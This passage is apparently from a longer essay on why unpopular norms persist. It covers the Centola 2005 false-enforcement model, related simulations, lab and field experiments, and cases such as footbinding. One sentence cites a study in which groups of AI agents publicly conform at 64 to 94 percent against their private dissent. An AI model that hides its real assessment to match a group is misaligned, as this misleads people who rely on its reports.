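| *S* | Strength of conviction | 1 for believers; for doubters, a random number up to 0.38 |
| *K* | Extra cost of enforcing | 0.125 for everyone |
| *W* | Need for enforcement | Share of neighbors whose behavior goes against the agent's own belief |

The pressure on an agent, *P*, is the number of neighbors pressing for compliance minus the number pressing for defiance, divided by the total number of neighbors. Each agent then follows these rules:

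- Compliance: *C* = −*B* if −*B* × *P* > *S*. Otherwise *C* = *B*.
- False enforcement: *E* = −*B* if −*B* × *P* > *S* + *K* and the agent is already acting against its belief.
- Sincere enforcement: *E* = *B* if *S* × *W* > *K* and the agent is acting on its belief.
- In all other cases, *E* = 0.

For a doubter, *B* is −1, so −*B* × *P* is *P*. A doubter complies when the pressure exceeds its conviction. It also enforces the norm when the pressure exceeds its conviction plus the cost of enforcing. A believer always complies, because no pressure can exceed a conviction of 1.

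Strong conviction makes a doubter less likely to enforce a norm they don't believe in and more likely to press neighbors to defy it.

At the start, everyone acts on their own belief and nobody enforces anything. The program then goes through the agents in random order, setting each one's *C* and then its *E* based on what its neighbors are doing at that moment. It repeats this until the pattern settles.

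### One step by hand

With eight neighbors, pressure comes in eighths, so it is easy to work out how doubters will respond.

| Neighbors enforcing the norm (net) | Pressure | Doubters who comply | Doubters who also enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

If three of a doubter's eight neighbors enforce the norm and none oppose it, the pressure is 3/8, or 0.375. The doubter enforces if *S* + 0.125 is less than 0.375, so *S* must be below 0.25. Since the doubters' convictions are spread evenly up to 0.38, about two-thirds of them (0.25/0.38) meet this condition.

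If three believers stand in a column with doubters all around them, each believer sees at least six of its eight neighbors defying the norm. *S* × *W* is therefore at least 1 × 0.75, far above 0.125, so all three start to enforce the norm.

The doubter beside the middle believer touches all three believers. If its conviction is 0.2, it complies and begins to enforce the norm. The doubter beside the top believer touches only two believers, but the new enforcer gives it a third enforcing neighbor, so it may give in too. The same thing happens on the other side of the column. The doubter directly above the top believer then has three enforcing neighbors, although only one of them believes in the norm. The cascade spreads outward from there, and most of the doubters it reaches have no believer near them.

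A believer enforces only while at least two of its eight neighbors defy the norm. Once the nearby doubters comply, the believers can stop enforcing, or even leave the grid, without changing anything, because the doubters are enforcing the norm on one another. A doubter needs a pressure of at most 0.38 + 0.125 = 0.505 to keep enforcing, and five enforcing neighbors supply 0.625.

Centola and colleagues illustrate the cascade with the same column of three, but they make an error. They have the two doubters beside the middle believer first press for defiance and then switch to enforcing the norm. No doubter could do both, because with three complying neighbors only doubters with a conviction above one-third press for defiance, and with three enforcing neighbors only those below 0.25 enforce falsely. The error should not affect the simulations, which follow the equations. But correcting it shows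 that about one doubter in eight would resist three believers, so a cascade must at first spread around some of the doubters.

### Five believers, or five hundred

When every agent could see every other agent, a tiny group of believers could not spread enforcement of the norm. Five believers in a population of 1,000 put a pressure of only 0.005 on each doubter, and an eighth of the population would have to be enforcing before even the weakest doubter joined in. In the simulations, a cascade required nearly a third, because the more stubborn doubters push back when they see others complying. Even so, universal enforcement is also an equilibrium in this population, since nobody would stop if everyone were already enforcing the norm.

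Limiting each agent's view to eight neighbors was not enough to change this. When Centola and colleagues scattered five believers at random among 995 doubters, most doubters saw no believer and the rest usually saw only one. A lone believer can make a third of its neighbors comply but can never make any of them enforce the norm. When they placed the five believers together, a cascade became almost inevitable.

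Adding more scattered believers increased enforcement at first, because some of them landed next to each other by chance. Past a certain point, it made enforcement less complete. Suppose a doubter has eight believers for neighbors, and each of them sees no other violator. For each believer, *W* is 1/8, or 0.125, which does not exceed *K*, so none of them enforces the norm. Small groups of violators could therefore survive in a population that mostly believed in the norm, whereas a population of frightened doubters would have made them comply. Under some conditions, five believers could get the whole population to enforce the norm when 500 could not.

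Believers who stood together in one block kept their effect as their numbers grew, because those on the edge always faced doubters and so had a reason to enforce the norm.

Next, Centola and colleagues replaced some of the ties between neighbors with ties to random agents elsewhere on the grid. Replacing up to 1 percent made little difference. Beyond that, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10 percent they stopped. On the regular grid, two agents standing two cells apart in a row have three neighbors in common. If everyone around the first agent enforces the norm, the second feels a pressure of 0.375. Random ties might leave them with one common neighbor and a pressure of 0.125, which is too low to make any agent start enforcing the norm.

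In the last variation, doubters who kept enforcing the norm came to believe in it. Each act of false enforcement added 0.0001 to a doubter's running total, and the doubter converted when the total exceeded its conviction. In the run that Centola and colleagues present, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by time step 80. Even with these conversions, enforcement collapsed at around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population was defying the norm.

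The weakest doubters convert first, and their convictions remain weak. An agent with a conviction of 0.1 can never enforce sincerely, because *S* × *W* cannot exceed 0.1. Before converting, it enforced the norm to hide its doubts, so it loses its reason to enforce once those doubts are gone. As converts stop enforcing, the pressure on the remaining doubters drops, until the stronger ones stop complying. The believers cannot restart widespread enforcement, because the agents who were easiest to frighten now comply willingly.

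This last result depends on the converts staying only weakly committed to the norm. If they became as committed as the original believers, they would enforce it whenever they saw two violators, and it would probably survive except among a few isolated holdouts. The Princeton men who grew more comfortable with drinking over a semester may have been converts of this kind. It would be useful to know whether they teased abstainers less afterwards.

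### Are the doubters mistaken?

Centola and colleagues argue that cascades spread because of a sampling problem, in which doubters judge the norm's popularity by a few unrepresentative neighbors. Seeing the whole population, or having a few random contacts, corrects the error.

The model does not require agents to misjudge what others privately want, because the agents have no beliefs about that. Doubters respond to actual pressure from other agents. Telling all 1,000 agents that 995 of them opposed the norm would not change their behavior, because no rule uses that information. Random ties stop a cascade in the model by spreading the enforcers too thinly, whether or not agents learn anything from those ties.

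The model therefore describes a coordination failure among the doubters, none of whom can safely stop alone. Misperception may still explain why they enforce the norm, since their fear of seeming insincere might fade if they learned that the people they were trying to impress were also pretending. The model leaves out this effect by keeping *S* and *K* fixed unless an agent converts.

Kitts's findings in the vegetarian cooperatives also count against the sampling explanation. Centola and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that more local interaction in those houses made members' perceptions of the norm more accurate. Members admitted their violations to close friends, and close friendships tend to cluster. The grid model includes pressure between neighbors but leaves out such admissions.

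Kitts's result concerns what members believed about the norm, not whom they punished, so close ties may still make enforcement harsher. The effect probably depends largely on the kind of tie. A cascade is much more likely to start on a street where neighbors watch each other closely but never talk frankly than among friends who admit to each other that they eat hamburgers.

### Which results depend on the assumptions?

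Centola and colleagues got much the same results when they tried larger grids, irregular grids, four neighbors instead of eight, and a version in which all agents updated at once. They also added as many committed opponents of the norm as there were believers, with equally strong convictions, but the opponents could not stop the cascade.

Muhammad, Zia and colleagues (*Agent-Based Simulation of Socially-Inspired Model of Resistance against Unpopular Norms*, 2019) simulated the same rules with 5 percent believers, and every doubter was complying after about five rounds. When they added activists who opposed the norm, only doubters near an activist changed. Most of the population changed only after they gave wavering doubters a built-in chance of switching, between 20 and 90 percent depending on their neighbors, so the larger change depends heavily on that assumption.

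The cost of enforcement, *K*, matters more than the shape of the grid. Bradford re-created the model in *Social Norms (Emperor's Dilemma)* and reported that the interesting results disappear when *K* changes. But Bradford's program differs from the original model. It uses half the correct value of *W*, and it does not subtract neighbors who press for defiance from those who press for compliance.

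The concern still holds under the published rules. If *K* is 0.375 or more, three enforcing neighbors cannot recruit even the weakest doubter, so enforcement does not spread from the column of three believers. If *K* is only 0.05, a single believer can recruit about a fifth of the doubters around it, so the believers may not need to be next to each other. Doubters would also find it easier to fight back. Frowning at someone carries very little risk, but a public accusation may provoke retaliation, so a result that holds for one may not hold for the other.

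Bradford also found it "somewhat strange" that believers enforce most when they are most outnumbered, and thought it more plausible that groups pressure their minorities. The finding that too many believers weaken enforcement comes directly from the rule that believers enforce most when outnumbered. If believers scolded every violator they saw, adding more believers would only increase the pressure.

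Researchers have since questioned the effect of random ties. In the 2005 model, people adopt a behavior only after several of their contacts have done so. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, studied a simpler model of this kind, in which a person normally needs two contacts who have adopted. They showed that random ties speed up the spread if people occasionally adopt after contact with only one. In simulations with 1,000 people, a chance of slightly under 1 percent of adopting this way was enough.

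Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, explained that random ties carry a behavior to more people, while clustered ties expose each person to it more often. Even under the conditions most favorable to clustering, clustered networks spread the behavior at least 5 percent better in only 22 percent of the cases they examined. Clustering helped mainly when people almost never adopted the behavior below the threshold and almost always adopted it above the threshold, as the main version of the 2005 model assumes.

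But Centola and colleagues also ran a version in which the chances of complying and enforcing rose gradually with pressure, and they reported that their conclusions held. Their results may differ from those of the newer models partly because their agents can change back. A doubter who starts enforcing by chance will stop at its next turn unless neighbors join in, whereas agents in the newer models never give up a behavior they have adopted. The newer models also leave out people who push against the behavior. Random ties may therefore help a fashion spread while still hindering false enforcement.

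In the gradual version, cascades sometimes began without any believers, when enough uncommitted doubters happened to waver, so a population can apparently come to enforce a norm that none of its members has ever supported.

The finding that cascades fail when everyone sees everyone else seems more robust. However, in *Why Do Opinions and Actions Diverge?*, Song, Cvetkovic and Su (2025) shifted a fully connected population of 300 agents by committing 60 of them to a new norm at the top of a scale from 0 to 1. The other agents started with opinions below 0.5. Each chose an action between its own opinion and the group's average action, giving 80 to 90 percent of the weight to the average. Their actions settled between 0.6 and 0.75, while most of their opinions stayed below 0.5.

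Those 60 agents were a fifth of the population. If the other agents' opinions average 0.25 and they give the group 85 percent of the weight, the group's average action settles at about 0.72. If only half a percent were committed, as with five believers among 1,000, it would settle at about 0.27, so a handful of believers would still make almost no difference. The agents also never punish one another, so only compliance spreads, not enforcement.

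### Unpopular norms without false enforcement

In *Growing Unpopular Norms*, Merdes (2017) objected that false enforcement is a very specific mechanism and hard to detect in real groups. None of the field research Merdes reviewed had found it. The wine and text experiments are better evidence, but they were done only in the laboratory.

Merdes built a model with no enforcement and no true believers. Agents join a network one at a time, each with a random preference from 1 to 11. A newcomer observes ten existing members, usually well-connected ones, and adopts the middle value among their behaviors and its own preference. Even if the first members are untypical, their behavior can spread because later members copy them and are copied in turn. The preferences of the best-connected 5 percent accounted for about half the variation in the final norm, while the average preference of the whole population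 accounted for 8 percent.

In a run that Merdes chose to illustrate the effect, the average behavior of 1,000 agents ended up 0.73 points from their average preference. New Princeton students misjudged one another's comfort with drinking by a similar amount, 0.78 points on an 11-point scale. In other runs by Merdes, the norm ended up near the average preference. The agents never reconsider their behavior, which helps keep an early error in place. If they could reconsider, a published survey might be enough to correct it, since they don't punish one another.

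Starting conditions can matter as much as the network. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 agents who all privately knew the truth but began with random public opinions. An agent would change its opinion only if the new one was no further from the truth and no more at odds with its neighbors. Clustering made agreement on the truth less likely, which fits the 2005 results. Connecting every agent to every other also made agreement less likely, which is hard to square with those results.

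The agents in the two models start from opposite positions. In the 2005 model, doubters begin by acting on their beliefs, and they continue to do so when they can see the whole population. In the model of Luo and colleagues, most agents begin by saying something they know to be false, and a dense network can keep them close to that position. Being able to see more of the population may therefore help an honest group stay honest but do little for a group that is already pretending.

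*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014) showed that a behavior preferred by only 20 percent of agents can become the norm when agents care more about matching one another than about doing what they like. But in the simulation that showed this, 78 percent of agents were already doing it at the start, including 90 percent of those who preferred it and 75 percent of those who didn't. The simulation therefore explains how an unpopular norm survives rather than how a few believers could establish one.

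Helbing and colleagues also compared two kinds of punishment. Agents who pressed others to copy their own public behavior established norms more effectively than agents who pressed others to do what they themselves privately preferred. People who punish according to their private preferences push in different directions, but if they punish according to their public behavior, even those who dislike the norm push the same way as those who like it. This means false enforcement can be very effective if people engage in it.

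### Real pressure and imagined pressure

Centola and colleagues distinguish three ways people can influence one another to keep up an unpopular norm. The first is conformist influence, which works on people who are unsure what is best. In the office where everyone stays until eight, a worker may assume that colleagues who stay late must be right about how to get ahead. The second is imagined enforcement. A worker may be sure the evenings are pointless but wrongly believe that those who stay would scold anyone who left. The third is real enforcement, in which colleagues would scold someone for leaving even though they dislike the evenings as much as anyone. The 2005 model represents this third case.

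Centola and colleagues cite witch hunts and the Soviet Union as possible cases of real enforcement. In witch hunts, accused people could save themselves only by naming their neighbors. In the Soviet Union, according to the economist Timur Kuran, people feared being denounced by neighbors whose enthusiasm was just as false as their own. The punishments in both cases are well documented, but the participants' private doubts are much harder to establish.

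In 2005 Centola and colleagues knew of no study that clearly favored one of the three explanations, and later evidence has only partly filled the gap. The laboratory experiment *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) found that people who can punish one another sometimes do so to uphold harmful norms, but people may sincerely support a norm that harms them. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* reports conformity rates of 64 to 94 percent in groups of AI agents with 16 private dissenters and four supporters, but agents can conform to a norm without enforcing it on others.

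Real and imagined enforcement look the same until somebody breaks the norm. The emperor's subjects only imagined the punishment, so one laughing child could end the pretense. In the 2005 model, where the enforcement is real, a doubter with seven neighbors who enforce the norm and one who openly opposes it faces a pressure of (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75, and keeps enforcing. With two opponents among the eight neighbors, the pressure is 0.5, and 99 percent of doubters still enforce the norm. With three, it falls to 0.25, and only a third of doubters enforce the norm, though two-thirds still comply with it.

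## Does the practice end when people learn what others think?

If people keep up a practice only because they wrongly expect others to punish them for stopping, it should end once they learn what the others think. But if the others really would punish them, the practice can continue even when everyone knows what the others think. The drinking campaigns were a weak test of this because they often didn't change students' beliefs about one another. Researchers have more control in laboratory experiments, where they can pay participants to prefer one option and decide how much each person learns about the other participants.

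### Paying people to want something

*Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) describes a direct test that David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy published in 2020. Participants repeatedly chose between two doors. Each choice earned a private amount, plus a social amount that rose with the number of others who chose the same door and fell with the number who chose the other one. Most participants did better with one door in the first half and with the other in the second half, but nobody told them about the change. Groups were more likely to stay with the old door when members were unsure what the others preferred and when the social amount was large.

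Smerdon and colleagues took this as support for pluralistic ignorance. But staying with the old door was also an equilibrium, so even someone who knew what everyone preferred would not have gained by switching alone. Knowing what others want can also help people out of a coordination failure, so the result does not prove that misperception alone kept groups at the old door.

In their own experiment, Duffy and Lafky put 288 students into 24 groups of 12. In each round, every student chose X or Y and earned a base amount multiplied by the share of the group that made the same choice. The base amount was $9 for the option the student currently preferred. For the other option, it was $3 in half the groups and $6.43 in the rest, where the pressure to conform was therefore stronger. Everyone preferred X at first, and then one student at a time switched to preferring Y until all 12 did.

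Suppose all 12 students in a $6.43 group now prefer Y but still choose X, so each earns $6.43. A student who switches to Y alone earns $9 × 1/12, or $0.75, though each would earn $9 if all 12 switched. Switching pays only for a student who expects at least five others to choose Y, or at least three others in the $3 groups.

Each group played two games of 20 rounds, and after every round the students learned how many people had chosen each option. All 12 of the $3 groups ended up choosing Y, as did 10 of the 12 groups under stronger pressure. The other two groups chose X almost without exception in both games. In one of those two groups, the students knew that exactly one person switched preference each round, so from round 13 they could work out that all 12 preferred Y. They kept choosing X anyway, although it was worth $2.57 less to each of them. A practice can therefore survive even when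 everyone can work out that nobody prefers it, though this happened in only one of the six groups that had both that knowledge and the stronger pressure.

In half the groups, the chance that someone switched preference in a given round was 75 percent, so students could not be sure how many now preferred Y. This uncertainty made no clear difference once Duffy and Lafky accounted for the slower change in preferences. But the students knew the odds, so they were unsure about the others' preferences rather than confidently wrong. The participants choosing doors had no warning that preferences would shift, so their situation was closer to pluralistic ignorance.

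Most groups may have escaped X because trying Y carried little risk. One or two students often chose Y early and then went back to X for several rounds. They risked only a round's earnings, and nobody could hold it against them afterwards. An office worker who tries going home at six may still be facing consequences a month later.

### What Saudi men thought about women working

The best field evidence that misperception can keep a practice going comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Each session had 30 men from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the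 men underestimated how many others in their session agreed, even though the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

The researchers then showed half the men the true figure for their session. Afterward, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

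They also ran an experiment with about 300 women whom a survey company was recruiting for a day's work. The women could make calls from home or earn 20 percent more by interviewing people in malls. Before choosing, some learned that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

| Outcome | Not told what men thought | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Man signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
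| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife later had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The rise in sign-ups came entirely from men who had underestimated support. Only half the men in the study saw the figure, each on his own phone, so nobody could tell who else knew. The men therefore could not use it to coordinate the way readers of a published poll can.

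Misreporting does not seem to explain the result either. In the national survey of about 1,500 men, 82 percent expressed support when asked directly, and a list experiment, which hides each person's answer, gave an estimate of 80 percent. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged other men's views only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly.

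Still, learning the truth did not end the practice. About two-thirds of the men who learned it took the gift card, and the researchers found no significant change in how many wives had jobs outside the home, though the study was too small to detect a modest one. Some of these men may have feared the minority who disapproved. Others may have thought that women in general should be allowed to work but not wanted it for their own wives. Some wives may also have been content with a job at home. About 61 percent of the wives already had jobs, but only 8 percent worked outside the home.

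A later survey at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that students underestimate support for women's employment. The patterns were markedly different for questions about how women's employment affects the family. A single question about what women should be allowed to do may therefore miss much of what people want at home.

Learning what others think can also bring out views that people had been hiding for fear of disapproval. Two weeks before the 2016 American presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, offered people online a bonus if they authorized a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Fewer accepted if they thought a surveyor might later discuss the choice with them. This difference disappeared among people who had just learned how popular Donald Trump was in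 their state, and among everyone after he won. The share who accepted in private did not change, so the news apparently affected what people would do in front of others, not what they wanted.

Learning that others share an opinion can reduce the actual penalty for voicing it, as well as the penalty people imagine. In a second experiment, Americans who opposed a Swiss ban on building minarets gave less money to an anonymous Swiss person who supported it. They gave more if they also learned that 57.5 percent of Swiss voters had backed the ban. The increase disappeared when the researchers stressed that the Swiss person had given the opinion anonymously, which suggests that participants had thought pressure to conform might explain the person's support.

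### Users who would pay to lose the app

Social media may trap people even when they are right about what others think. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers might later make a real offer at a random price and hold them to their answers.

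| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants on campus also get an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on their own, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay even more to shut them down, so other people's use seems to make them worse off. Among users who wanted a shutdown, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, cited by 76 percent of the Instagram users and 40 percent of the TikTok users. For comparison, only 5 percent of students said they would prefer a world without a maps app.

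Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform when pricing a campus-wide shutdown. The average was negative because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it. Among TikTok users the share was 60 percent, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the app. People may want a month's break from it on campus without wanting to abolish it. College students may also differ from other users.

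Whether this is a coordination failure depends on what students would do if everyone else quit. In the second row of the table, about 70 percent of users still valued access when others were also getting offers to leave, so an agreement to quit might not hold. If they would want to return even to an empty platform, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and ending it would take a rule with a penalty. But the second row describes a campus where only some people leave, and the value of access might fall below zero if nearly everyone did.

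Students in the experiment were also never told how many of their classmates wanted the platforms gone. A student who learned that most of her friends did might find it easier to suggest leaving together, but she would still have a reason to stay until they agreed to leave.

### Footbinding and genital cutting

Campaigners in China persuaded families to give up footbinding together. Families had bent young girls' toes under and bandaged their feet tightly to keep them small, a practice that crippled Chinese women for about a thousand years. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Parents who thought it useless still bound their daughters' feet because no respectable family would otherwise accept the girls as wives.

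Private opposition and official bans had achieved little. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and 1847, without success. Influential writers condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it gave the unbound daughters someone to marry. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

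In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99 percent in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie's account predicts such a sudden drop. But a revolution and a new ban in 1912 happened in the same period, and the campaigners also spread arguments against footbinding itself, so some families may have changed their minds about it. The figures cannot show how much of the drop came from the pledges.

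Mackie thought that female genital cutting in Africa was the same kind of convention and that pledges could end it. Mackie later reported that villagers in Senegal had come up with the pledge on their own and that it had succeeded in the village of Malicounda. Development agencies now spend millions of dollars a year on programs based on this idea. The programs often lead up to a festival where families publicly declare that they have stopped the practice.

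Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2015, turned the argument into a model and tested it in Sudan. In the model, a family that cuts its daughters bears a cost *c*, which includes the girl's pain and the danger to her health. A successful marriage is worth *b*, and only families with the same practice can marry. If *p* is the share of families that cut, then on average:

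- a family that cuts gets *pb* − *c*
- a family that does not cut gets (1 − *p*)*b*

The two are equal when *p* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), which is 70 percent if *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. Each family then does better to cut if more than 70 percent of families cut, and better to stop if fewer do. So in a village where everyone cuts, a campaign that persuaded slightly more than 30 percent of families to stop would lead the rest to follow. The model also predicts that in any settled community nearly all families cut or nearly none do.

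To check this, the researchers studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Because parents might give campaigners a false answer, photographers took pictures of the girls' feet instead. Families there apply henna to a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls during a routine medical exam. In one community every girl had been cut. In each of the others, some girls had been cut and others had not, and there was no gap between the high and low rates.

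A village might still contain two separate marriage pools, one in which families cut their daughters and one in which they don't. If so, adults' attitudes should fall into two groups. Efferson and colleagues tested whether 2,260 adults more readily linked positive words with pictures of cut or uncut girls. Communities with more positive associations with uncut girls had lower cutting rates, so the test seems to have measured real attitudes. But the scores had a single peak, with many people near the middle, rather than forming two groups.

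These results are strong evidence against the idea that whole communities are stuck in a practice that every family would give up if the others did. Families apparently differ in how much they want to cut, and many who cut live next door to families who do not. But the researchers did not claim that marriage prospects never matter, and every community had some families who said they would refuse a marriage over cutting.

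In a mixed community, the trap may hold only some of the families. Suppose 45 percent of families would cut in any case, 25 percent never would, and 30 percent would do whatever is better for their children's marriages. Suppose also that the tipping point is still 70 percent. If the 30 percent cut, the rate is 75 percent and they have reason to continue. If they all stop, the rate falls to 45 percent and they have reason not to start again. A pledge could therefore protect many girls without changing the minds of the families who favor cutting.

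In an article from the University of Zurich, Vogt warned that public declarations may only attract families who were already inclined to stop. A festival attended by 30 percent of a village would look the same whether those families had just abandoned a practice they felt trapped in or had never cut their daughters. Researchers could tell the difference only if they had recorded what families did, and why, before the campaign began.

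### Why change can come suddenly

When such a practice does end, it can end quickly. Kuran explained sudden revolutions by what he called preference falsification, in which people publicly take a position they privately reject in order to fit in. Each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition it would take for them to join in. Nobody can see these thresholds because they depend on people's private views and on the risks of speaking out.

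Suppose one worker in the ten-person office goes home on time whatever the others do. Two more would leave once two people had left, and the other seven would each wait for a different number to leave, from three up to nine. On most evenings one person goes home and nine stay. Then one of the two quarrels with the manager and now needs only one person to go first. She leaves, which brings the number to two, so the next worker leaves, and the rest follow one by one until the office is empty. A survey the day before would have shown almost no change in opinion.

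Kuran argued that many people in the late Soviet Union opposed the regime but thought others supported it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a referendum would quickly have corrected this belief. That would have lowered many people's thresholds at once, because opposition seems safer when people know it is common. But a cascade can happen without such news. The office workers, for example, responded only to how many people had left. A norm can even collapse because people come to believe in it, as it did in the 2005 model when converts stopped enforcing it.

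The theory is hard to check against history. Kuran wrote that natural experiments are "seldom precise enough", and once a regime falls, its former supporters have a reason to say they always hated it. Duffy and Lafky found that students falsified their preferences in both directions. Those whose preference changed early tended to hide it, while those who still preferred X late in the game often switched to Y anyway.

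In that experiment, stronger pressure to conform delayed change but made it faster once it began. Among the groups that switched, those under stronger pressure took an average of about two rounds in their second game to go from a quarter of members choosing Y to all of them choosing it. The other groups took about four, with open disagreement along the way. A group under strong pressure can therefore look settled shortly before it changes.

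In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues measured how large a committed minority must be to set off such a change. They put people online into groups of about 20 to 30 and paid randomly matched partners for giving the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who insisted on a different one. The rest of the group switched when these people made up about a quarter of it or more, but not when they made up less.

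The share needed to change a norm is not always a quarter. In the naming experiment, the names meant nothing to the participants, who lost little by changing them, and the committed minority faced no punishment. In Duffy and Lafky's game, a student who preferred Y needed three of the other 11 students (27 percent) to choose it in one version and five (45 percent) in the other. The required share could be even higher where true believers resist.

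James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested a threshold model in 2021 with participants whose preferences gradually changed. In 96 percent of cases, the model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a norm that had become harmful to it. Many groups kept such norms. This happened even when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. In an earlier version of the work, opinion polls helped groups change. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that participants in that version already had full information, so the polls must have worked by helping people move together rather than by correcting a mistake.

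### Telling the explanations apart

Disclosure is therefore a better test when people learn the truth separately, as the Saudi men did, than when a whole group hears it at once. Before any disclosure, researchers can ask each member privately not only whether they like the practice, but also what the others think, whether they would stop alone, and whether they would still take part after everyone else had stopped. The answers should differ as shown below, though a real group may include people who fit different rows.

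| Why the practice lasts | Private questions | Public disclosure of the answers | Joint commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members misjudge one another | Most dislike it and overestimate how many others approve | Members stop, even one at a time | Works, but is not needed once people know the truth |
| Coordination failure | Most dislike it, and would stop if enough others did but not alone | It can continue, unless the news helps people move together | It ends, and nobody gains by starting again |
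| Prisoner's dilemma | Most want it to end for everyone, but would take part even if others stopped | It continues | Breaks down unless there is a penalty for taking part |
| Members want it after all | Most would keep it even if everyone were free to stop | It continues, perhaps more openly | Attracts mainly those who already wanted to stop |

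## Does the practice count as something the group wants?

A survey can show what each member wants, but people also talk about what the group wants. If all ten workers in an office would rather go home at six, but for years they have stayed until eight and made trouble for anyone who leaves earlier, it sounds odd to say that the office prefers to stay until eight, and just as odd to say that it prefers to finish at six. A group preference is the group's own ranking of options, and philosophers and economists disagree about what it takes for a group to have one. The disagreement rarely matters when members openly do what they privately like, but it matters a great deal for an unpopular norm.

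### Judging by what the group does

We often work out what people want from how they behave. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) turned this habit into a theory. To predict what something will do, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs and desires. He applied the method to chess computers and even thermostats, so on his view a group does not need a brain to qualify.

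Deborah Tollefsen argued in *Interpreting Organizations* that organizations also qualify as agents, but she added the requirement that an agent have a point of view from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility.

An unpopular norm looks at first like a goal of this kind. If one worker leaves at six, the others press her to stay the next evening, and if another retires, the replacement soon learns to stay late. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's remark that some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "with great vigor" and absorb small disturbances. In the 2005 grid model, doubters kept enforcing the norm on one another even if every believer left.

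But if the group really has the goal, knowing this should also help us predict what happens when circumstances change. If the building closed at six for repairs, colleagues who wanted to work late together would look for a café, while those who stayed only to avoid disapproval would go home. Likewise, an anonymous survey showing that hardly anyone minds if others leave would end the late evenings if people had misjudged one another, but not if they liked staying. In both cases, we need to know what the members want and fear to predict what the office will do.

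The assumption that Chinese families simply wanted bound feet would have seemed right for a long time, because footbinding survived official bans. But that assumption would not have predicted that the practice would disappear from Tinghsien within a generation.

An individual can also drop a goal after learning something new. A man saving for a house may stop when he finds out that it floods, and nobody concludes that he never wanted it. But he learned something about the house, whereas the workers who read the survey learned only about one another. One could reply that the office discovered what it had wanted all along. In that case, what the office wants depends on its members' private wishes, and its behavior was a poor guide to them.

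*Explaining collective agency* also rejects the view that we can ignore how a group works inside. Dennett's own rules support looking inside too, since he thought that we should normally attribute to a system desires for what it believes is good for it, and that a harmful desire needs a special explanation. If every worker would be better off without the late evenings, their fear of one another explains why they stay, and we don't need to add that the office wants to stay.

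It may still be convenient to say that the office "wants" people to stay late, as a thermostat "wants" a warm room. This description could help a new employee decide whether to leave at six, but it gives nobody a reason to satisfy that "want".

### When everyone would rather stop

A group's ranking can instead be built from its members' rankings. The least controversial rule for doing this is unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015) explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle requires anyone judging on society's behalf to prefer one option to another if every member does.

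Each of the ten workers is better off if all go home than if all stay, whether they have misjudged one another, are in a coordination failure or face a prisoner's dilemma. Any rule that respects unanimity therefore ranks stopping the late evenings above continuing them, and we can apply such a rule without knowing why the practice has lasted.

To find out whether the workers want the practice, we need to ask whether they prefer an office where everyone stays to one where everyone goes home. If someone instead asked "Will you stay tonight?", all ten might say yes because each expects the others to stay. That answer would only show what each will do given what the others do.

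Harvey's family raises another problem, because all four would have voted for the trip to Abilene even in a secret ballot.

| | Would Harvey enjoy it? | Would his wife? | Would her mother? | Would her father? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
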